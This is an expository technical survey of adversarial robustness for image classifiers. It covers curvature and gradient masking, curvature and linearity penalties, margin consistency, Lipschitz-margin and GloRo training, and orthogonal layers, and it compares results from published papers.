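The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko divides the lead by its largest slope in a whole ball, but a penalty measures the slope only at the centre. The two slopes can differ widely if the function is curved, meaning that its gradient changes quickly. For example, the score x + x² has slope zero at −0.5, although the boundary is half a unit away.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculate how much curvature shortens the distance. They consider two classes and treat the loss near an input as a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the decision, s the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The Euclidean boundary distance is then at least

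(s/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1),

and it equals this value if the gradient points in the most curved direction. The table shows the distance in that case for c = 1.

| Gradient length s | No curvature | ν = 4 | ν = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

When the curvature is strong, making the gradient a hundred times smaller moves the boundary by only about a tenth. However small the gradient becomes, the distance cannot exceed √(2c/ν), because a step of that length in the most curved direction is enough to reach the boundary.

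Curvature of this kind is common in ordinary networks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, examined 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top for 100 ImageNet classes. For each image they computed the largest drop in margin that the gradient predicts for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25, and used it as the unit for three quantities: the margin λ, the amount κ by which a single gradient step falls short of the prediction, and the *drift* ρ, the extra drop that a many-step attack achieves. The image survives the attack if

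λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0.

Suppose λ is 2 and κ is 0.3. The image survives with 0.8 to spare if ten steps produce a drift of 0.5, but not if 200 steps raise the drift to 1.4.

One network, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct decisions under a 10-step attack but only 8.4% under 200 steps, while another lost only 2 percentage points. The survival rate under 10 steps had no rank correlation with the later drop (−0.006), but the median drift after 10 steps had a correlation of 0.81. Drift also closely tracked how much the attack gained by turning away from the initial gradient. So in the fragile networks, the gradient at the image was a poor guide to where the boundary was.

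### Shrinking every score

As with a linear score, shrinking all of a network's scores by the same factor lowers a penalty on their gradients, but it also shrinks the margin and leaves the boundary where it is. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) therefore bases its robustness guarantee on the ratio of the margin to the local Lipschitz constant.

Small margins increase the training loss, which limits this shrinking but does not prevent it. Suppose a linear score has one training point at distance 1 from the boundary, so that the point's margin equals the length of the gradient, and training can change only the scale. With the logistic loss plus λ times the squared gradient length, where λ is now the penalty strength, the best gradient length is 2.8 for λ = 0.01 and 1.2 for λ = 0.1. The stronger penalty more than halves the gradient, but the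 distance to the boundary is still 1.

The unit that Huang and colleagues chose avoids this problem because the margin and the predicted drop scale together. When they measured the extra drop in raw score units instead, its correlation with the later collapse was only 0.58.

### A confident network has a flat loss

A penalty on the loss gradient has the opposite weakness, because a network can lower it by making its scores larger. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), flattens out as the score grows, so at a score of 10 its slope with respect to the score is only about 0.000045. If the score gradient has length 100 at that point, the loss gradient has length only 0.0045, even though the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is just 10/100 = 0.1.

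The loss at the boundary is log 2, or about 0.69, so one can also try to estimate the distance from the loss. If the score is linear, the results are as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Distance |
|---|---|
| Loss and its gradient | 153 |
| Loss, its gradient and its curvature at the input | 1.7 |
| Score and its gradient (exact here) | 0.1 |

Including the curvature greatly improves the estimate, but it is still 17 times too large because the curvature of the loss also grows toward the boundary. Doubling the score everywhere lowers the loss gradient to 0.0000004 but leaves the distance to the boundary at 0.1.

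Attacks that follow the loss gradient can also miss a nearby boundary when the gradient is small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that computer arithmetic can round a small gradient to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and projected gradient descent was ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the attack far more successful without changing any of the network's decisions.

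Their remedy is to attack a different quantity:

−(true class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change this ratio, so the scale of the scores cannot hide a nearby boundary. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack is based on this ratio. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 networks.

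### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking is the general name for this failure, in which adversarial changes exist but the gradients are of no use for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways a defence's design can cause it. A step such as rounding may have no useful derivative, random operations may make each computed gradient unreliable, or a very long computation may make gradients vanish or explode.

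"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports gradient masking in seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving each with an accuracy of 9% or less. The attacks replaced steps that had no useful derivative with smooth approximations when computing gradients, averaged gradients over many random draws, or rewrote the computation to avoid a long loop. Adversarial training, one of the two defences without masking, kept an accuracy of 47% under attack.

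The usual checks for masking compare attacks whose relative strength is known in advance. An attacker who can use the network's gradients can do everything an attacker without them can. If a gradient-based attack fails where a gradient-free attack or changes transferred from another network succeed, it has missed a nearby boundary. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack misses, and larger permitted changes should cause more errors. With no limit on the change, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can replace the image with one from another class.

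Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their example is a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. Adding it to an adversarially trained network for 100 ImageNet classes raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6% under ten steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, which is lower than without the defence. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence of a distant boundary. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls for a numerical measure of masking instead of a checklist.

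Masking can also arise unintentionally. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks with different numbers of steps and tested them with a much stronger attack at 8/255.

| Steps in the training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
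| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Adversarial training with one or two attack steps made the loss so jagged around each image that attacks with few steps failed, even though the decision boundary remained close. The loss became almost linear near the images when training used four or more steps.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training flattens the loss. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 38.0% under a one-step attack at 4/255 and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After further training on attacked images, these rose to 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap between the two attacks almost closed because the gradient at the image now predicted the loss nearby. To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained networks directly for low curvature, using a method they named CURE, for curvature regularisation.

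The curvatures of the loss are the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives, H. The sum of their squares equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. Computing H is impractical for images, but Hz is approximately the change in the gradient over a short step hz, divided by h. CURE uses one direction per image, the unit vector z with the same signs as the loss gradient, because the loss tends to curve most in about that direction. The penalty is

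‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss. The finite step is essential for ReLU networks, whose scores consist of flat pieces and so have no curvature at almost any single point.

They started from ordinary networks and trained them with the penalty for 20 passes through the data. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

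| Network and training | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Lower curvature thus gives most, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training. The larger network's accuracy barely changed when the attack ran for 100 steps (41.1%). A gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, as expected if the network's gradients are not masked.

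Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The network kept 37.6% accuracy, only about two points less than under their weakest attack, so its robustness was real. But CURE was still less accurate than adversarial training (45.4% against 48.8%) when they retrained both with a smooth activation function.

### Penalising departures from linearity

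Qin and colleagues propose *local linearity regularisation* (LLR), which measures the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the permitted ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

Adding and subtracting the linear term, and then applying the triangle inequality, gives

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

A small gradient therefore limits the loss throughout the ball only if γ is also small. In the logistic example, extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise in loss of 0.0005 over a distance of 0.1, but the true rise is 0.69. The loss gradient is small at the point even though the score is steep, and γ reflects that steepness.

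Training searches for the δ with the largest error, then penalises both that error and |δ·∇ℓ(x)| for the same δ. The search can miss the worst δ, so the method gives no certificate. Qin and colleagues also show that, under a quadratic approximation of the loss, a small γ implies a small gradient term if the network gives the true class a reasonable probability. The cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so it can be nearly linear across the ball only if the scores hardly change there. Including the gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

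The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for WideResNet-40-8 networks with a smooth activation. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy.

| Training | No attack | Attack on the closest rival | Attack on every class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
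| LLR | 86.3% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training does slightly better than LLR under the weaker attack but three points worse under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues suggest that some masking may occur even in standard adversarial training.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate without attack. It needed two search steps instead of 30, which cut the training time from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware. At 16/255, its accuracy under attack was only 6.1%, about the same as for adversarial training, and its accuracy without attack fell to 51.2%.

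The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images and only the weaker kind of attack, because targeting all 1,000 classes would have taken days. A stronger test could lower them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later reached 51.6% at the same radius under AutoAttack with a plain gradient penalty, which does not require a search for a worst point. They used a more modern network, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether penalising γ is still worth the extra computation.

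### When does the margin track the distance?

The distance to the boundary equals the margin divided by the margin's average slope along the shortest path to it, measured in the direction of that path. If this average is about the same for every input, the margin alone ranks inputs by distance. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network *margin-consistent* if, of any two inputs, the one with the larger margin is also farther from the boundary. They prove that a network has this property exactly when, for every attack radius, some margin threshold separates the inputs that an attack within that radius can push across the boundary from those it cannot.

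A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. If the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 1, one input may have margin 0.9 and lie at distance 1 from the boundary, while another has margin 0.5 and lies at distance 3. Both satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but the input with the larger margin is closer to the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the property on networks trained to resist attacks, most of them from a public collection. They estimated each distance with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, so the estimates are upper bounds on the true distances. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.74 means that the rankings agree on the order of about 87% of pairs.

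| Dataset and norm | Networks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm | 17 of 19 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm, exceptions | 2 of 19 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, infinity-norm | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, infinity-norm | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In the consistent CIFAR networks, a margin threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the other images. In the two exceptions, it wrongly flagged about 83%. One exception was among the most robust networks tested, with 63.9% accuracy under attack, so robustness does not imply margin consistency. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge the boundary distance, but this may be a coincidence, since a network trained with one of these methods had a τ of 0.66 in the 2-norm.

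Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the property holds when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead to the boundary. For the two exceptions, they trained a small additional network to predict the distance to the boundary, using the outputs of those layers as input. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other, so the layers held information about the distance that the margin did not reflect.

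In a consistent network, computing the margin takes a single run, and attacking 500 images was enough to estimate the robust accuracy on all 10,000. But the estimate is not a certificate, and Ngnawé and colleagues did not test inputs from other sources or inputs designed to have a misleadingly large margin.

They also did not study networks with ordinary training, where almost every image is close to the boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours, also says that the distance has little meaning in such networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in 84 trained networks, most of the images whose predicted class changed under perturbation had small margins. In the convolutional networks, the margin was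 almost unrelated to how far a perturbation moved the scores. This fits the explanation based on similar slopes, but these perturbations were not worst-case attacks.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that robust training makes the margin informative. A small change that alters the decision leaves the image just across the boundary, where the margin must be small if the scores change slowly. Their detector therefore rejects inputs whose margin is small relative to an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and attacks of Euclidean length up to 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of the unattacked images. When the network was adversarially trained, the detector rejected 32.2% of them and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.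 As with CLEVER, its estimate can be too low, so Zhang and colleagues count a detection as certified only if the estimate is large enough for their proof to apply.

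## How can training enlarge the certified distance itself?

Training can directly enlarge the certified radius, which in the Euclidean norm is the margin divided by √2 L, where L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of scores. A gradient penalty does not include the margin, so it can fall without moving the boundary.

### Raising the scores of the wrong classes

An input with margin M has a certified radius above ε if M is greater than √2 L ε. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, builds this condition into the usual loss. At each step it computes the scores, bounds L from the current weights, adds √2 L ε to every score except that of the true class, and applies the cross-entropy to the result. The true class then comes out on top only if the certified radius exceeds ε. With two classes the loss is

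log(1 + exp(√2 L ε − M)).

Lowering √2 L ε by 0.1 reduces this loss exactly as much as raising M by 0.1, so training improves both at once.

Scaling up the scores now lowers the loss only for inputs whose certified radius already exceeds ε. Suppose the true class scores 3, its only rival scores 1, and L is 1. For ε = 1, doubling the scores, which also doubles L, lowers the loss from 0.44 to 0.27. For ε = 1.5, it raises the loss from 0.76 to 0.82.

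For the other inputs, shrinking all the scores towards zero lowers the loss to 0.69. If ε is so large that hardly any input can reach it, this is the best solution for the whole training set. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions are optimal when ε is extremely large, and describe their method as interpolating between the original network and a constant one.

Lipschitz-margin training adds little computation. One step of power iteration per training step keeps the estimate of L up to date, which takes about as long as adding one image to each batch. On a small network for images of 28 by 28 pixels, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. This is larger than the median change of 0.97 that an attack needed to fool the same network after ordinary training.

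Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and compared their method with two that limit the weight matrices without using the margin. The table shows accuracy under an optimisation-based attack for three sizes of input change, measured by Euclidean norm.

| Training | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
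| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Limiting the weights alone hardly improved on weight decay, partly because batch normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through them and can cancel the limit. Lipschitz-margin training includes these layers in L, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from the margin. The certified radii on this larger network were also much smaller, with a median of just over 0.029.

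Brau and colleagues present the loss as a smooth version of a hinge loss,

max(0, √2 L ε − M),

which is zero as soon as the input has a certified radius of ε. The smooth loss never reaches zero, so it continues to push certified inputs farther from the boundary.

### An extra class for inputs without a certificate

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, leaves the existing scores alone and adds one more output, for a class that means "not certified". Its score is

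highest score of any class except the predicted one + √2 L ε.

If the extra class's score exceeds that of the predicted class, the network gives no prediction. With scores 3 and 1 and L = 1 again, the certified radius is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. At ε = 1 the extra class scores 1 + 1.41 = 2.41, which is below 3, so the input is certified. At ε = 1.5 it scores 1 + 2.12 = 3.12, which is above 3, so the network gives no prediction.

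Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy with an extra class, "not certified", which is never the correct label. The loss is therefore low only if the true class scores higher than both the other original classes and the extra class. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant modelled on TRADES. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the original scores plus a penalty on the difference between the probabilities with and without the extra class, so the user can weight accuracy against robustness.

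If a third class scored −2, Lipschitz-margin training at ε = 1 would also raise its score, to −0.59, while GloRo would leave it at −2. Leino and colleagues consider this an advantage of GloRo, because the boundary with a low-scoring class is usually far away and needs no correction.

The extra class also allows a guarantee that covers all inputs at once. No useful classifier is robust at every input, since some inputs lie on the boundary. But if the network assigns the extra class to every input without a certified radius of ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other can never receive different ordinary classes, because their midpoint would lie within both certified radii and have to belong to both classes.

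Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with BCP, a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park that trains with local Lipschitz bounds. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 36/255, GloRo reached a certified robust accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for BCP. On MNIST, with a radius of 1.58, GloRo reached 62.8% and BCP 47.9%. GloRo was also faster on CIFAR-10. Training took about 1.5 hours, compared with 2.6 for BCP, and certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8. Randomised smoothing certified 64.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, but it took more than ten hours and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

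Training against the bound also made the bound tighter. For the CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound on the global constant was 15.8, compared with millions after ordinary training, and a search found slopes of up to 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, using it would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. The local constants the search found averaged only 3.7, so the network is still much flatter around most test images than its global bound implies.

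Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in certifiers including GloRo's reference code. Brau and colleagues report a demonstration in which the GloRo code declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images robust at a distance of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. The demonstration shows that someone can exploit the code, but it does not show that Leino and colleagues' own figures are wrong.

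### Offset, temperature and EMMA

Adding √2 L ε to all the wrong scores has the same effect as subtracting it from the true one. Brau and colleagues use this to write Lipschitz-margin training in the more general form that Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022:

loss = t × cross-entropy of (scores − m for the true class) / t.

The *offset* m is the lead the true class needs before it counts as ahead, and is typically √2 L ε. The *temperature* t determines how sharply the loss separates inputs on either side of the offset. A small t brings the loss close to the hinge, while a large t spreads the training effort over both near and far inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, a larger t improves certified robust accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs.

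The temperature matters most in networks whose layers fix L at 1, because their margins are small. At t = 1 and with no offset, a small increase in an input's margin lowers the loss 1.3 times as much when the margin is 0.2 as when it is 0.6. At t = 0.1, the factor is 48.

The 2023 paper *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* introduced EMMA (Efficiently Margin Maximization). EMMA replaces the single offset with a separate offset for each wrong class, and recomputes these offsets for each input during training. According to Brau and colleagues, the purpose is to require a large radius against the classes close to the input instead of against all classes equally.

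### Finer bounds during training

Each of these losses depends on how tight L is. If L is ten times too large, training has to make the margin ten times larger than necessary or flatten the network more than necessary. Some methods therefore train with more precise information about the network.

A ReLU network is exactly linear in the region around an input where no unit switches on or off. Inside this region, the formula for a linear classifier gives the distance to the decision boundary and the distance at which each unit would switch. The smallest of these distances is a certified radius, because no smaller change leaves the region or reaches the boundary. Leino and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein that trains networks to have larger linear regions.

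In the network ReLU(3x) − 3 ReLU(−x), both units switch at x = 0, which is also the decision boundary. At the input x = 1, the linear region therefore certifies the true distance of 1, while the product of layer norms certifies only 0.3. Adding a unit that switches at x = 0.9 would reduce the radius certified by the linear region to 0.1, even if that unit barely affected the score. A large network has many units, so training has to push many switching points away from each training input.

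A local Lipschitz bound can hold even when some units switch on or off within the ball around an input. The bound can leave out any unit whose output is constant throughout the ball, and this never makes the bound larger. In 2021 Yujia Huang and colleagues trained networks with such bounds, using a version of the ReLU that is also flat above an upper cut-off, so that more units stay constant. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.7% certified robust accuracy at 36/255, about two points more than GloRo. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, they reached 23.4%, one point more than GloRo. These gains are modest given that the bound must be computed separately for every input. This fits the theorem of Leino and colleagues that a global constant is enough in principle.

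### Maximising a lower bound on the distance

In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) include the certified radius directly in the training objective. For each other class j, they use a separate Lipschitz bound L_yj on the difference between the scores of the true class y and class j.

To compute L_yj, they developed LipLT, a method that lies between the product of layer norms and the slower semidefinite programs. It splits the ReLU into two terms, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁, the first term is linear, so its constant is half the norm of the product W₁W₀. The second term contributes at most half the product of the separate norms. In the small network above, W₁W₀ is 6 and the product of the norms is 10, so LipLT gives 3 + 5 = 8, compared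 with 6 from LipSDP and a true constant of 3. For deeper networks, LipLT applies the same split at every layer, and its bound is never larger than the product of norms.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network with the ordinary cross-entropy for one pass through the data on MNIST, or ten on the other datasets. Without this start, the network learns badly or not at all.
2. For each batch, compute the bounds L_yj, using a few steps of power iteration that continue from the previous batch.
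3. For each correctly classified input, divide the lead over every rival by its bound. The smallest quotient is the certified radius.
4. Replace the minimum with a smooth version, −(1/t) log Σ exp(−t × quotient), where t sets how closely it follows the minimum.
5. If the certified radius is at most a cut-off r₀, subtract λ times the smooth radius from the cross-entropy. Otherwise use the cross-entropy alone.
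6. Update the weights with the derivative of this objective, which includes the effect of the weights on the bounds.

The smooth minimum gives every rival class some weight. With quotients of 0.2 and 0.25 and t = 5, the closer rival receives 56% of the weight and the other 44%, so training pushes both boundaries away. Training with the exact minimum would push away only the closer one.

The next table shows certified robust accuracy, with accuracy on unattacked images in brackets. Fazlyab and colleagues used ReLU networks, while the GloRo networks used an activation function that preserves length.

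| Method | MNIST, 1.58 | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 47.9% (92.4%) | 51.3% (65.7%) | 20.1% (28.8%) |
| GloRo | 62.8% (97.0%) | 58.4% (77.0%) | 22.4% (35.5%) |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 55.8% (96.3%) | 60.7% (77.4%) | 23.4% (36.9%) |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 63.4% (96.3%) | 64.2% (74.8%) | 18.0% (24.0%) |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is clear. On MNIST, Fazlyab and colleagues report beating the previous best by 7.5 points, but they list GloRo at 50.1%, while Leino and colleagues had published 62.8% for it. In a second experiment with the same settings, Fazlyab and colleagues' own method reached only 62.0%, so the two methods are about equal on MNIST. Their Tiny-ImageNet result is the lowest in the table, although they call it on par with the state of the art. Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, and to save time they used a cruder bound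 for the last layer.

Much of the benefit on MNIST came from tighter Lipschitz bounds. For the trained network, the average bound on the lead between two classes was 64 with LipLT applied to each pair, 266 with the product of norms for each pair, and 2,760 with the √2 L formula and the product of norms. The comparison favours LipLT somewhat, because the network was trained to make the LipLT bounds small.

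The strength of the penalty also had an abrupt effect. On CIFAR-10, the certified robust accuracy was 0% for λ = 1 and λ = 5, but 64.2% for λ = 15. Accuracy under attack hardly differed, at 73.5% for λ = 1 and 72.3% for λ = 15. The stronger penalty apparently made the network provably robust without making it harder to attack, but the attack may have been too weak to test either network properly. It took 100 steps of size 0.001. If that size is a Euclidean length, the attack could move an image by at most 0.1, less than the permitted 0.141.

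### Inputs that are already far from the boundary

Certified robust accuracy counts an input once, however far its certified radius exceeds the required radius ε. If ε is 0.5, raising one input's radius from 1 to 2 adds nothing to the total, while raising another's from 0.45 to 0.55 adds one input. The training objectives differ greatly in how much weight they give to each of these inputs.

*Certificate regularisation*, an earlier method by Singla and colleagues, subtracts γ times the margin from the cross-entropy for every correctly classified input. The reward per unit of margin therefore never falls below γ. In *logit annealing*, by contrast, the reward falls to almost nothing once an input is far enough from the boundary. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from the loss with offset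 and temperature and multiply it by a power of the remaining doubt:

loss = −t (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after the offset and temperature, and β sets how quickly the effort fades.

The table shows how much each objective falls per unit of extra margin when there are two classes, L is 1 and the target radius is 0.5. The other settings are illustrative: t = 0.25, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, with λ = 1 and a cut-off of 0.5 for the method of Fazlyab and colleagues.

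| Objective | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate regularisation | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GloRo | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Radius penalty with cut-off | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Offset and temperature | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Logit annealing | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.00002 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Certificate regularisation puts two thirds as much training effort into an input at three times the target radius as into one at half the target radius. The radius penalty with a cut-off has no effect beyond the target, where only the cross-entropy continues to influence training.

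Moving the boundary away from one input can bring it closer to another. Suppose two inputs of different classes are a distance of 1 apart on a line, the boundary lies between them, and the score equals the distance to it. The two radii then add up to 1 wherever the boundary is. Suppose it is 0.2 from the first input and 0.8 from the second, so only the second is certified at ε = 0.4. If training rewards each unit of margin equally, moving the boundary doesn't change the total reward, so it stays where it is. If training rewards margin only up to 0.45, it moves the boundary to 0.45 from the first input, because this increases the first input's reward without reducing the second's. The second input is then 0.55 from the boundary, and both are certified.

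Lai and colleagues argue similarly that a whole network with a small Lipschitz constant L cannot give every training input a large margin, because the constant limits which functions the network can represent. They support this with a lower bound on the average margin loss, but the bound is informative only if L times the average length of the inputs is small. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 29, so for a 1-Lipschitz network on these images, the theorem motivates the new loss but does not prove that the limit applies.

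Fazlyab and colleagues give more direct evidence. They varied the cut-off r₀ on CIFAR-10, kept everything else the same, and trained once per setting.

| Cut-off r₀ | Accuracy, no attack | Certified robust accuracy at 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75.7% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 61.0% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 made the network less accurate and reduced the number of test images certified at the target radius. The best cut-off was about 1.4 times the target radius, both here and on MNIST. A cut-off somewhat above the target probably helps because new images tend to have smaller margins than training images.

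Lai and colleagues tested logit annealing by comparing the distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation produced the widest spread and the longest tail of large radii, as one would expect if it keeps moving the decision boundary away from inputs that are already far from it. Logit annealing certified more images than either of the other methods at every radius up to about 0.6.

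On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet, an existing network whose training estimates the Lipschitz constant of each layer and keeps it small. Changing only the loss to logit annealing raised certified robust accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the same change to the smaller of two networks raised certified robust accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255, but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255. The inputs whose margins the loss stops increasing are the ones that affect certified accuracy at a larger radius, so the offset and the speed of annealing have to suit the radius at which the certificates will be used.

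## What is gained by building the Lipschitz bound into the layers?

The losses in the last section compare the margin with a Lipschitz bound L, usually the product of the layers' spectral norms. This product is larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant when one layer's most stretched direction does not line up with the next layer's. This does not happen if every weight matrix is *orthogonal*, meaning that its transpose is its inverse. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it has no most stretched direction, and the product of the norms is 1 at any depth.

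Brau and colleagues group the methods for building such networks by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the layer or the optimiser, which is the procedure that updates the weights.

### A penalty in the loss

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, penalise the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero when W is orthogonal (I is the identity matrix). After each ordinary update of the weights, they take one step that reduces this penalty:

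W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The step changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³, which moves it towards 1. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = 1/2 this is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. With that β, a singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. Cisse and colleagues take only one step per update, because repeating it to convergence would take too long and could undo what the network had learned from the update. With β = 0.01, one step lowers a singular value of 1.1 only to 1.098.

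The constraint therefore holds only approximately. If ten layers each have a norm of 1.1, the product of the norms is 2.6, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 is 2.6 times too large. Limiting the length of each row would not solve this, since a matrix with two identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of √2.

In a residual network, adding a block's input to its output can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block itself is 1-Lipschitz, so Parseval networks use a weighted average of the two instead.

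### Exponential and Cayley maps

A layer can also compute its weight matrix from parameters, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Training then adjusts the parameters without any constraint. Two such formulas start from a *skew-symmetric* matrix A, which changes sign when transposed. Any square matrix θ can be used to construct A as θ − θᵀ.

The exponential map is

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

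The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. The Cayley map is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Here WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The middle factors can swap places, and everything cancels to I.

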